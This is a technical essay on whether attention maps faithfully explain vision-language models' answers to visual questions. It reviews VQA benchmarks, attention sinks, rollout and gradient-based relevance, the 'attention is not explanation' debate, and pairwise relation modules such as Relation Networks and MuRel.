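# Whether attention maps faithfully explain the visual reasoning of vision-language models

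## Attention maps, visual questions and what a faithful explanation is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and asked what colour the bus is, it might answer "red". To produce that word, the model computes attention weights, numbers that set each image region's share when the model combines visual information. Researchers often draw these weights over the photograph as a heat map, called an attention map. If the bus is bright on the map, its region received a large weight. A viewer will naturally conclude that the model answered "red" because of the bus, but that is a stronger claim, and researchers were already debating its counterpart for text-only models in 2019.

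People want such maps for practical reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list debugging, legal guarantees and health-critical guarantees among the uses of explanations in general. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of map, gives the examples of a radiologist reading a generated report and an auditor checking a claim, who both need to know which part of the image an answer came from. A radiologist who accepts a finding because the map highlights the correct lung needs the map to show what the model actually relied on, whereas a developer looking for a bug can use a rough hint.

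### The task

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave visual question answering its familiar form, in which a system is given an image and a free-form question about it, and both question and answer are in ordinary language. They collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images and asked ten people to answer each question. A system's answer earns a third of a mark for each person who gave the same answer, up to one full mark. Nearly 90% of the human answers were single words.

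Because the answers were short, a network could treat the task as a choice from a fixed list, and most of the models from 2015 to 2020, the VQA networks, did so. The 1,000 most frequent answers covered about 83% of all answers in the 2015 data.

A system can answer "What colour is the bus?" in a single look, by finding the bus and reading off its colour. To answer "What is the woman left of the door holding?", it has to find the door, then the woman to its left, then the object in her hand, and name that object. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) represents questions of this kind as small programs. Its program for the colour of an apple on a white table selects the table, filters for white, follows the relation "on" to the apple and queries its colour. The question about the woman would need two relations in a row, "left of" and "holding".

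Hudson and Manning generated 22 million such questions over 113,000 images. The best network they tested scored 81.5% on questions about whether an object exists but only 46.2% on questions about a relation, while people scored 88% and 89%. Part of the network's gap between the two question types has nothing to do with vision. A network given only the question still scored 74.3% and 33.2%, presumably because an existence question usually takes a yes or a no. The best network beat those scores by about 7 points on existence and 13 on relations.

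The blind network exploits the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs for a type of question, regardless of the image. Most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden, so a model that guesses well can appear to use the image.

### Soft attention in the VQA networks

A VQA network first turns the image into a set of regions, each with its own feature vector. Early models cut the image into a grid. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) used a 14 by 14 grid, which gave 196 regions of 32 by 32 pixels. Later networks took their regions from an object detector. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017), the detector proposes boxes around things like heads, wheels and signs, and each box gets a vector of 2,048 numbers.

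Write q for the vector that encodes the question and v_i for the vector of region i. Soft attention then works like this. A small learned function gives every region a score for this question:

s_i = score(q, v_i)

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

And the network adds up the region vectors in those proportions:

v = Σ_i a_i v_i

Suppose three regions, bus, road and sky, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the bus region has two-thirds of the weight in v. The network combines v with q and scores every answer on its list. The attention map is the weights a_i drawn over their regions.

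The design of Anderson and colleagues is about as favourable a case as there is for reading attention as an explanation. It has one set of weights per question, so it is clear which map to draw. All information from the region vectors reaches the answer through v, so the weights describe a real bottleneck in the computation.

Yang and colleagues took the reading further. Their network adds v to the question vector and uses the sum to query the image a second time. For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first map covers the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second narrows to the dogs. They presented the pair of maps as reasoning in steps, and the maps do suggest a search. But on DAQUAR-ALL, a set of questions about mostly indoor scenes, the second pass raised accuracy only slightly, from 28.9% to 29.3% with one way of encoding the question and from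 29.2% to 29.3% with another. A third pass brought no further gain on any of their test sets.

Another criticism, made by Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues (2019) in *MUREL*, is that soft attention reduces visual reasoning to selecting relevant regions. Each region gets only one number, so high weights on a woman and a door don't show that she is standing to the left of it.

### Attention in a present-day VLM

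The VLMs of 2025 and 2026 are made of several parts, each with its own weights. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical layout: a vision encoder that turns small square patches of the image into vectors, a merger that compresses each 2 by 2 block of those vectors into one visual token, and a language-model decoder that writes the answer. A token is the unit the decoder works on, which in text is a word or piece of a word. Google's Gemma 3 reduces an image of 896 by 896 pixels to 256 visual tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors then go into the decoder's context just like the embedding of any other token.

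The decoder is a stack of layers, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, every one with its own weights. In a given layer and head, the current token t produces a query vector and every available token j produces a key vector. The weight from t to j is a softmax over their dot products:

A(t, j) = softmax_j (query_t · key_j / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, spell out how a picture comes of this: take the weights from one text token to the visual tokens, fold them back into the grid of the image, and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph.

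Anyone who draws an attention map has to pick a layer, a head and a source token, or decide how to average over them. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL are built on language models for which Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and 32 query heads per layer. That makes 1,152 maps for each source token, and 57,600 for an answer of fifty tokens.

A common approach is to average attention across heads and layers. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) takes the mean over heads and then over layers, after setting attention to the very first token to zero. That token is a typical attention sink, which draws a lot of weight whatever the question and carries little content. But averaging can hide informative heads. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the averaged map of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an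 open VLM, was sparse and noisy, while the 24th head of layer 14 repeatedly focused on the object mentioned in the text. Three such heads were enough to locate objects about as well as some models specially trained for the task. To find them, they kept heads that put much of their weight on the image, then preferred those whose weight formed a compact cluster. This rule favours heads with tidy maps, and good localisation does not by itself show that the model's answers depend on those heads.

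The choice of source token matters too. Kang and colleagues read the map from the last token of the input text. Others read it from the words of the answer, but Chen and colleagues found that with "duck neck" as the target, this map highlighted the wing. They attribute the error to the preceding text, which influences every token's attention. Their own method starts from a token in the prompt, averages the heads of the last layer and subtracts the pattern of neighbouring marker tokens. On one Qwen2-VL model, it put 9.7% of the map's weight inside the named part of an object, against 2.5% for attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers. The clean-up steps may account for some of the difference, but both methods produce "attention maps" of the same model on the same images.

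The softmax in a decoder runs over the system text, image, question and already generated words together, as *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) explains, so the image gets only a share of the attention weight. Kang and colleagues found that this share was small in most heads. If a published map is scaled to its own brightest patch, readers can't see how large the share was, because a head with 2% of its weight on the image produces as vivid a map as a head with 60%.

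The vision encoder has its own attention maps, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* plots separately. In a model with this layout, the encoder processes the image without the question, so its maps are the same whether someone asks about the bus or the sky.

Some newer models do not have ordinary attention maps for every layer. According to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026), 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 decoder layers use linear attention, which uses less compute and omits the usual softmax over all tokens. Only the remaining quarter of the layers have ordinary attention maps.

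Researchers must therefore choose which of a VLM's many attention maps to examine. If they choose a layer and head in advance, they can learn something from where the map is concentrated. A map that highlights the bus is very weak evidence if they picked it after looking through a thousand candidates.

### Faithful, plausible, robust

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An attention map is plausible if its bright regions are the ones a person would point to, and faithful if they are the ones the answer depended on.

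Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary case to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. A text system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct output, but the highlights don't reflect how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that a person who could see by eye that an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation. They also exclude evidence that humans have labelled as correct, because an explanation should work for the model's mistakes too.

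Work on VQA has often treated attention that looks plausible to people as a faithful explanation. Cadene and colleagues write that the region scores of their network "match human intuition and can be used to explain the model's decision", as if the first claim supported the second. Hudson and Manning measured how much attention fell on the region relevant to a question, found roughly 80%, and took this as the degree to which a network grounds its reasoning in the image. But for an explanation, grounding means that the answer depends on the image content the question is about, which overlap does not establish. The score also fell to 43% when they replaced object boxes with grid squares, so it partly reflects how the image is divided into regions.

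Robustness is a third property, and it belongs to the model rather than the map. A robust model keeps its accuracy when the test data differ from the training data in a stated way. The bus example shows that each of the three properties can occur without the other two. Suppose a network has learned that buses are red and answers "red" from the question alone, while its attention map highlights the bus. The map is plausible but unfaithful, and accuracy stays high until the network is tested on images from a city with blue buses. A second network reads the colour from the livery on the bus stop, and its map highlights the stop. This map looks wrong but is faithful, and the network fails when the stops and the buses no longer match. A third network may name bus colours correctly everywhere, even though the map chosen to explain it has little to do with how it does so.

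So there are three questions to ask, and each kind of evidence answers only some of them.

| Evidence | Does the map look right? | Does the model use what the map shows? | Does accuracy survive a shift in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human gaze or marked evidence | Yes, directly | No | No |
| Hiding the highlighted regions, with random regions as a control | No | Yes, for the regions | No |
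| Replacing attention weights or switching off heads | No | Yes, for the weights | No |
| Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark | No | No | No |
| Accuracy under changed answer priors, as in VQA-CP | No | Only a hint | Yes, for that one shift |

The middle question is the hard one because nobody can observe a model's reasons and compare the map with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the results vary between tasks and models. Heat maps also assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. This is roughly acceptable for the question about the colour of the bus, but it is false for the one about the woman left of the door, because the door matters only through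 its position relative to her, and a map with one number per region cannot represent that relation.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task and set of inputs. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They consider searching for such counter-examples unproductive, and do not conclude that faithful explanation is hopeless. By their standard, an attention map could be good enough for the bus and still mislead about the woman.

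## What an attention weight records, and what it leaves out

In the sum v = Σ a_i v_i, an attention weight sets only a region's share. It does not show what the region's vector contains or what later layers do with the result. *AnswerMap* describes the weight as a record of how much the model read a position, with nothing linking it to the answer. A small calculation shows how much a region's weight can differ from its effect on the answer.

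### A large weight that adds nothing

Suppose a VQA network scores an answer by measuring v along a fixed direction u, the direction that favours that answer. Since v is a sum, the score splits exactly into one contribution per region:

u · v = Σ a_i (u · v_i)

If three regions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their vectors have values of 0, 2 and -1 along u, the total score is 0.5.

| Region | Weight | Value along u | Contribution | Score without the region |
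|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | -0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | -1 | -0.1 | 0.67 |

(The last column rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one again.)

Region A is the brightest spot on the map but adds nothing directly to the answer's score. All the support for the answer comes from B, and without B the score turns negative. Removing A makes the answer more likely, because its share of the weight passes to the other two regions. It is therefore wrong to read the map as "this answer, because of A", since A works against the answer by taking weight from B.

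The example depends on the values along u differing between regions. If they were all equal and positive, the weights would rank the contributions correctly. Training pushes a network to put weight where the useful content is, which is presumably why so many maps look sensible, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The example also assumes that the score is linear in v. With further non-linear layers, the contributions no longer add up exactly, and they hold only for small changes around the actual input. The contributions are then harder to compute, but the weights are no better as a substitute for them.

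### Visual attention sinks

Some tokens in current VLMs behave much like region A. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a few visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B drew high weights from every word, so the attention maps for "knife" and "cup" highlighted the same off-target patches. They called these tokens visual attention sinks, after the similar sinks already known in language models.

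A sink has huge values in a few fixed dimensions of its hidden state, the vector that the decoder holds for that token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same ones that spike for the token that opens the text. The base language model has them too, so the behaviour is probably inherited from it. For a hidden state x, Kang and colleagues compute

φ(x) = max over the sink dimensions d of |x[d]| / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

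and count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. On 100 test questions, this value split the highly weighted visual tokens into two clear groups. The spikes appear in layer 2, and the sinks persist to the last layer.

They measured what sinks contribute by the length of the vector that a token adds through a head, ‖a · xW‖, where a is the attention weight and W is the head's matrix for turning a token's state into output. Sinks added much less than the average visual token, despite their large weights. Length is a cruder measure than the contribution in the table because it ignores direction. A short vector can't change the answer much through that head, but a long one may point in a direction irrelevant to the answer.

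Kang and colleagues also blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, on a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the image. Performance barely changed, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens clearly reduced it. They note that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and that they drew new random tokens at each layer, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. I still expect an unfamiliar state to cause errors more often than it hides them, so the lack of damage from blocking sinks looks fairly solid.

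Most sinks lie in the background, but so do most visual tokens, so location is a poor way to recognise a sink. In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in background areas, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

The weight on sinks may still be useful. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other visual tokens in selected heads, and accuracy on GQA rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. But when they did this in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on the benchmarks they tried. They had also taken weight from text sinks, so the collapse doesn't isolate the effect of the visual sinks. Sinks may absorb weight harmlessly when a head has nothing useful to add, since the softmax forces the head's weights to sum to one.

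They suggest hiding the attention sinks to get a more reliable map. This removes bright patches that the answer hardly depends on, but the remaining patches still show only attention weights. The tidier map will look more plausible whether or not it is more faithful.

### Swapping a cup and a plate

A relation between objects causes a different problem. Suppose an image has a cup on the left and a plate on the right, and the question is "is the cup left of the plate?" The network gives both regions a weight of one half. Each region's vector is the sum of an appearance part (c for cup, p for plate) and a position part (L for left, R for right). Now swap the two objects:

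cup on the left: ½(c + L) + ½(p + R)

plate on the left: ½(p + L) + ½(c + R)

Both lines equal ½(c + p + L + R). The correct answer changes from yes to no, but the pooled vector stays the same, so the network must give the same answer both times and get one wrong. The attention map also stays the same, with two equally bright regions on the objects a person would point to.

This example needs more assumptions than the one about region A, and each of them can fail:

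- **Equal weights.** If the cup gets 0.7 wherever it stands, the pooled vector leans towards L in one image and towards R in the other, and a later layer could answer from that. If the object on the left gets 0.7 whatever it is, the pooled vector leans towards c or towards p, which also gives the answer away.
- **Appearance and position simply add.** If "cup on the left" has a pattern of its own that isn't the sum of "cup" and "left", the two pooled vectors differ even with equal weights. Image encoders do mix appearance and position to some degree.
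- **Each vector describes only its own region.** If the cup's vector already registers a plate to its right, the relation is present before attention starts.
- **The answer depends on the image only through v.** This is true of a network with a single pooled look, but not of a VLM decoder with many layers.

Few real networks will meet all four conditions exactly, so the example doesn't prove that soft attention can't handle relations. But it does show a more general limit of attention maps. With equal weights, the network can answer correctly if it uses joint coding but not if it uses additive coding, and the map is identical in both cases. The map therefore doesn't show whether the network represented "left of" at all. One remedy is to compute a vector for each pair of regions, so that the network represents the relation separately.

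### Several maps in a row

A sequence of maps might seem to show a relation that a single map can't. The stacked attention network of Yang and colleagues uses v_1 + q as the query for its second map, where v_1 is the pooled vector from the first. For the earlier question about what the woman left of the door is holding, the first attention step might put the door's appearance and position into v_1. The second scoring function then has to combine that position with the word "left" in q and give high scores to regions on the correct side. If it succeeds, the second map highlights the woman.

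The relational reasoning happened inside the scoring function, between the two maps. "Is the woman left of the door?" and "is the woman taller than the door?" could both produce a map of the door followed by a map of the woman, even though the comparison that follows is different. The maps would also look the same if the network got that comparison wrong.

The MAC network, which Hudson and Manning presented in 2018, breaks a question into steps more explicitly. It is a chain of cells, each passing a memory vector to the next. Each cell first computes attention weights over the question's words and uses the weighted sum of the words as its instruction for that step. It then scores every image region against the instruction and the memory, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and merges the weighted sum of the regions into the memory.

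Each step thus produces one map over the words and another over the image. If the word weights peak at "left of" while the image weights peak at the woman, a viewer has some clue about the operation. But the word weights are also attention weights, and they apply to word vectors that an encoder has already mixed with their neighbours. Neither map shows the learned matrices that carry out the operation.

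A sequence of maps therefore shows where the model attended and in what order, but not whether the later steps used the results of the earlier ones. There is some reason to doubt that they did in the stacked network, since its second attention step added little accuracy.

### What depth does to a map

In the older VQA networks, a region's vector describes that region and perhaps some of its surroundings. A transformer's tokens are less closely tied to single regions, because the vision encoder mixes information across patches before the decoder starts, and every decoder layer mixes tokens again. By layer 20, the token at the position of a bus may hold information about the road, the sky or the text of the prompt. A large attention weight on that token means that the model read whatever information had accumulated there.

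Attention is also only one of the routes through a layer. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* writes the update as

X(l+1) = X(l) + ΔX_attention(l) + ΔX_feed-forward(l)

where X(l) holds the vectors of all tokens at layer l. The first term is the residual connection, which carries everything forward unchanged and bypasses attention. The last comes from the feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. An attention map describes part of the middle term. From the geometry of these updates in 15 models, the paper concludes that attention mainly rearranges information that is already there, while the feed-forward networks add new directions. If that is right, a good deal of the content forms in a place that no attention map covers.

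In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that how well attention weights matched each word's influence on a small six-layer text model depended on the layer. The model predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared that ranking with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about -0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last, with wide variation between sentences.

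### Rollout and gradient-weighted relevance

Abnar and Zuidema's best-known remedy is attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. Let W(l) be the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, and I the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Then

A(l) = 0.5 W(l) + 0.5 I

rollout(l) = A(l) · rollout(l-1), starting from rollout(1) = A(1)

Multiplying the matrices is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path from a token back to the input and adding up the products, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

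Suppose that in layer 1 the bus token puts 0.9 of its attention on the sky token and 0.1 on itself, while the answer and sky tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the answer token puts 0.8 of its attention on the bus and 0.2 on the sky. Rollout includes the residual connection, so the bus token's row in layer 1 becomes 0.55 for itself and 0.45 for the sky, and the answer token's row in layer 2 becomes 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for the bus and 0.1 for the sky. Rollout then gives the bus 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the sky 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28. The sky therefore gets slightly more weight than the bus under rollout, although the bus has four times the sky's weight in the raw layer 2 map.

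On the verb task, rollout reached a correlation of 0.71 with the blank-out scores in the last layer. On a sentiment model, its correlation with input gradients was 0.13, little better than the 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the comparisons all used importance scores taken from the network under study. I think such scores are the right reference for judging faithfulness, but two small text models are limited evidence.

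Rollout assumes that information mixes linearly in proportion to the weights, that the residual connection and attention matter equally in every layer, and that heads can be averaged. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and the content of the vectors, so region A in the table would still rank highest. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in a decoder, where tokens can only attend to earlier ones, rollout is biased towards the start of the input unless corrected. In a VLM whose visual tokens run row by row, that bias would presumably favour the top of the picture.

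"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a token back to each input. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the verb model, but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it slow for an image with several hundred.

Gradient-weighted relevance brings in the answer. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer and colleagues, can be written as

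B(l) = I + mean over heads of (G(l) ⊙ R(l))⁺

relevance = B(L) · … · B(2) · B(1)

G(l) is the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to the attention weights of layer l. R(l) holds relevance scores for the same weights, computed by passing the output score backwards through the network. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. A simpler version from 2021, for models that take images and text, replaces R(l) with the attention weights.

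The simpler version corrects the map in the region A example, where the gradient with respect to a region's weight is the region's value along u. Multiplying weight by gradient gives the true contributions of 0, 0.6 and -0.1, so A drops off the map. Setting negatives to zero also removes C, so the map doesn't show that C counted against the answer. The map is specific to an answer, so "red" and "blue" can have different maps for the same image and question, whereas raw attention from a fixed token gives both the same map.

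The method assumes that a gradient, which describes the effect of very small changes, is a good guide to what matters overall, and that positive evidence can be averaged over heads and multiplied through layers. Deletion tests are needed to check whether these repairs pick out regions that the answer depends on. Neither repair helps with the cup and the plate, since both still return one number per region.

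### The dispute over text models

Researchers debated most of this on text models first. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM. This recurrent encoder processes text in both directions, so each word's vector can depend on all the other words. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

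The test of agreement ranked words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.37 on film reviews but only about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately raised τ to about 0.65 on both. The attention layer worked the same way with either encoder, so the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words probably explains the lower agreement.

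Jain and Wallace then held the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights, either shuffling them or searching for a very different set that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative set highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were easy to find on most of the data. Positive diagnoses of diabetes from hospital notes were an exception, which they attributed to a few decisive words.

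*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's inputs, regardless of how the encoder has already transformed the words. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights aren't arbitrary. In the great majority of cases, though, removing it didn't change the predicted class.

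Removing items in order of their gradients generally flipped a model's decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later found a similar pattern, with attention correlating better with the importance of the intermediate vectors than with that of the input words.

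The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results and attacked the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, so weights that someone inserts by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model that could have produced them. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation and need not be the only one. Their paper adds four tests:

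- **Uniform weights.** They trained networks with all weights equal. On news topics the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was doing almost nothing there. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." On the diabetes data the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the same network eight times from different starting points. On part of the diabetes data the weights varied a lot anyway, which makes the hand-made alternatives there less impressive.
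- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905, against 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with uniform ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different weights. This worked. On film reviews it kept an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. As a guide for the simple network, those weights scored only 0.700.

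The guide test shows that learned weights carry real information about which words are useful. That isn't quite faithfulness, because a weight can mark a useful word even if the LSTM didn't use that word in the way the map implies. The trained adversary seems to me the more important result. It shows that two complete networks can make nearly the same predictions with different maps, which partly undermines the title of Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper. They say the result should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account in the weights.

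How much attention weights affect a model's output depends partly on the network. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) modified the LSTM to keep its word vectors more distinct. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output significantly, which it had not done in the ordinary LSTM.

### Which arguments carry over to images

The argument from mixing applies more strongly to VLMs. The BiLSTM in these experiments mixed information across words in one layer, whereas a VLM mixes its inputs through a vision encoder and then dozens of decoder layers. A VQA network that attends once over detected objects is closer to the encoders that process each word separately, where attention did best.

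The argument that different weights can give the same result also applies to vision-language models. Take a head that reads 576 visual tokens, each with a value vector (the content that the head passes on) of 128 numbers. A change in the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies 129 linear equations, one for each of the 128 numbers and one to keep the weights' total the same. That leaves at least 447 independent ways to shift the weights without affecting the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions corrections for these shifts (the null space) and for the length of the vectors among the repairs that the debate prompted. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the head computes all its weights from one query vector and so could never produce most of those alternatives.

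The test with uniform weights has a direct counterpart in visual question answering. A network that relies on which answers were common in training barely needs the image, so its attention map can explain little of the answer, however sensible the map looks.

It is less clear how easily one could find alternative maps for visual questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that a two-way classifier outputs a single number, which many different weightings can produce. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversaries also trained for question answering and sentence inference failed to produce different weights. By analogy, the map for "is there a bus?" should be easier to replace than the one for "what does the sign on the bus say?", but these experiments all used text.

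Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the criticism that attention isn't faithful doesn't undermine work aimed at plausible rationales. But that defence doesn't help a radiologist, who needs a faithful map.

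## How pairwise relation modules work

Swapping the cup and the plate left the pooled vector unchanged because each region entered the sum on its own. A pairwise relation module instead passes two regions together through one function before summing, so swapping them can change the result. Several groups built such modules for VQA networks between 2017 and 2019. Some also drew pictures of the regions and relations that supposedly led to an answer. Unlike attention maps, these pictures are meant to show relations as well as regions.

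### Relation Networks

The simplest design is the Relation Network, from Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. It applies the same small network g to every pair of objects, adds up the outputs, and passes the total to a second network f, which scores the answers:

answer scores = f( Σ_i Σ_j g(o_i, o_j, q) )

Here o_i is the vector of object i and q is the question vector. Because g receives the question, it can give small cubes little influence when the question is about a large sphere. All pairs share one g, so the network has to learn "left of" only once. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects.

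The function g has to be non-linear. If g were A·o_i + B·o_j, its sum over all pairs of n objects would be n(A + B) Σ o_i, which depends only on the sum of the regions, so the swap would again be undetectable. A non-linear function of single objects could also work, by encoding the cup's position in one dimension and the plate's in another for f to compare. But that requires separate dimensions for everything a question might mention, whereas g takes both objects as input at once.

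The "objects" are cells of a grid. A convolutional network shrinks an image of 128 by 128 pixels through four layers, each of which halves the grid's width and height, so 8 by 8 cells should remain, giving 64 objects and 4,096 ordered pairs. As Santoro and colleagues point out, a cell may hold background, a texture or several things together.

The Relation Network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as "Is the cube the same material as the cylinder?" People scored 92.6%, and the published score for a network with stacked attention was 68.5%. Part of the gap between the two networks came from training, because the researchers' own tuned version of the stacked attention network reached 76.6%. The gap was larger on questions that compare an attribute of two objects. The published attention network scored 52.3% on these,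 about the same as guessing from the question type (51.3%). The tuned version scored 75.4% and the Relation Network 97.1%, so better training closed about half the gap between stacked attention and the pairwise module.

A second test used flat images of six coloured squares and circles, with separate relational and non-relational questions. The Relation Network scored above 94% on both kinds. When fully connected layers replaced it, accuracy on relational questions reached only 63%. On questions about the shape of the nearest or furthest object, accuracy was 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between square and circle. This comparison doesn't involve attention, so it shows only that processing objects in pairs works better than using fully connected layers.

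A Relation Network has no attention map because it gives every pair a weight of one in the sum. Pairs differ in influence only through the output of g, the function applied to each pair.

### Inside the MuRel cell

CLEVR scenes contain a few simple shapes, but Cadene and colleagues applied the pairwise idea to photographs, using 36 detected regions per image. Each region has a vector s_i of 2,048 numbers and a box b_i that gives its position, width and height. Their MuRel cell processes these regions in four steps.

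1. **Mix the question into each region.** The cell computes m_i = B(s_i, q). B is a bilinear fusion, which means that each output number is a weighted sum of products, with one factor from s_i and one from q. Soft attention would reduce the match between region and question to a single score, but m_i keeps 2,048 numbers.
2. **Compare every pair.** The pair vector is r_ij = B(b_i, b_j) + B(m_i, m_j), with separate learned weights for the two terms. The first term can learn positions such as "left of" or "on top of", and the second can learn which contents go together. Cadene and colleagues expect the sum to capture relations such as "wear" and "hold".
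3. **Collect the context.** For each region, e_i = max over j of r_ij, taken separately in every dimension. The first number of the woman's context may therefore come from the door and the second from the cup.
4. **Update the region.** The cell adds the context to the fused vector, x_i = m_i + e_i, and adds the result to the old region vector, so the new s_i is s_i + x_i.

A full bilinear fusion of two 2,048-number vectors into a third of the same size would need 2,048³ weights, or about 8.6 billion. MuRel breaks this table of weights into smaller factors, which keeps the whole network at around 60 million parameters.

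With 36 regions, the module compares 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs, including each region paired with itself. Each pair has 2,048 numbers, so one pass produces about 2.7 million numbers, compared with the 36 weights of a single soft-attention map. The same cell then runs again on the updated vectors. The woman's vector now contains context from the first pass, so the network can build on relations it has found. After the last pass, the network takes the maximum over the regions in each dimension to get one vector s, then fuses s with q to score the answers. The paper's worked examples use three passes.

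Cadene and colleagues chose the maximum to reduce noise, because a sum or an average would force all regions to interact. The maximum is also needed to detect when the cup and the plate swap places, if their boxes are the same size. Write P_LR for the position term from the left box to the right one, and S_cp for the content term from cup to plate. The pair vector from the cup to the plate is P_LR + S_cp before the swap and P_RL + S_cp afterwards, so the cup's own context can reflect the change. But if the network summed over pairs and then over regions, the total from these two pairs would be P_LR + P_RL + S_cp + S_pc both times, and the swap would again make no difference. More passes wouldn't help, because a bilinear function summed over all pairs depends only on the totals of its inputs. On the published equations, then, the final vector can keep the difference only because the network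 takes a maximum.

### Graphs with one weight per pair

Other designs treat the regions as nodes of a graph and give each pair a single number. *Learning Conditioned Graph Structures for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Norcliffe-Brown, Vafeias and Parisot, 2018) combines each region with the question into a joint vector z_i. The strength of the link between two regions is the dot product z_i · z_j. Each region keeps its 16 strongest links, a softmax turns them into weights, and the region combines its neighbours' vectors using those weights. Eight learned position filters scale each neighbour's vector by its distance and direction from the region.

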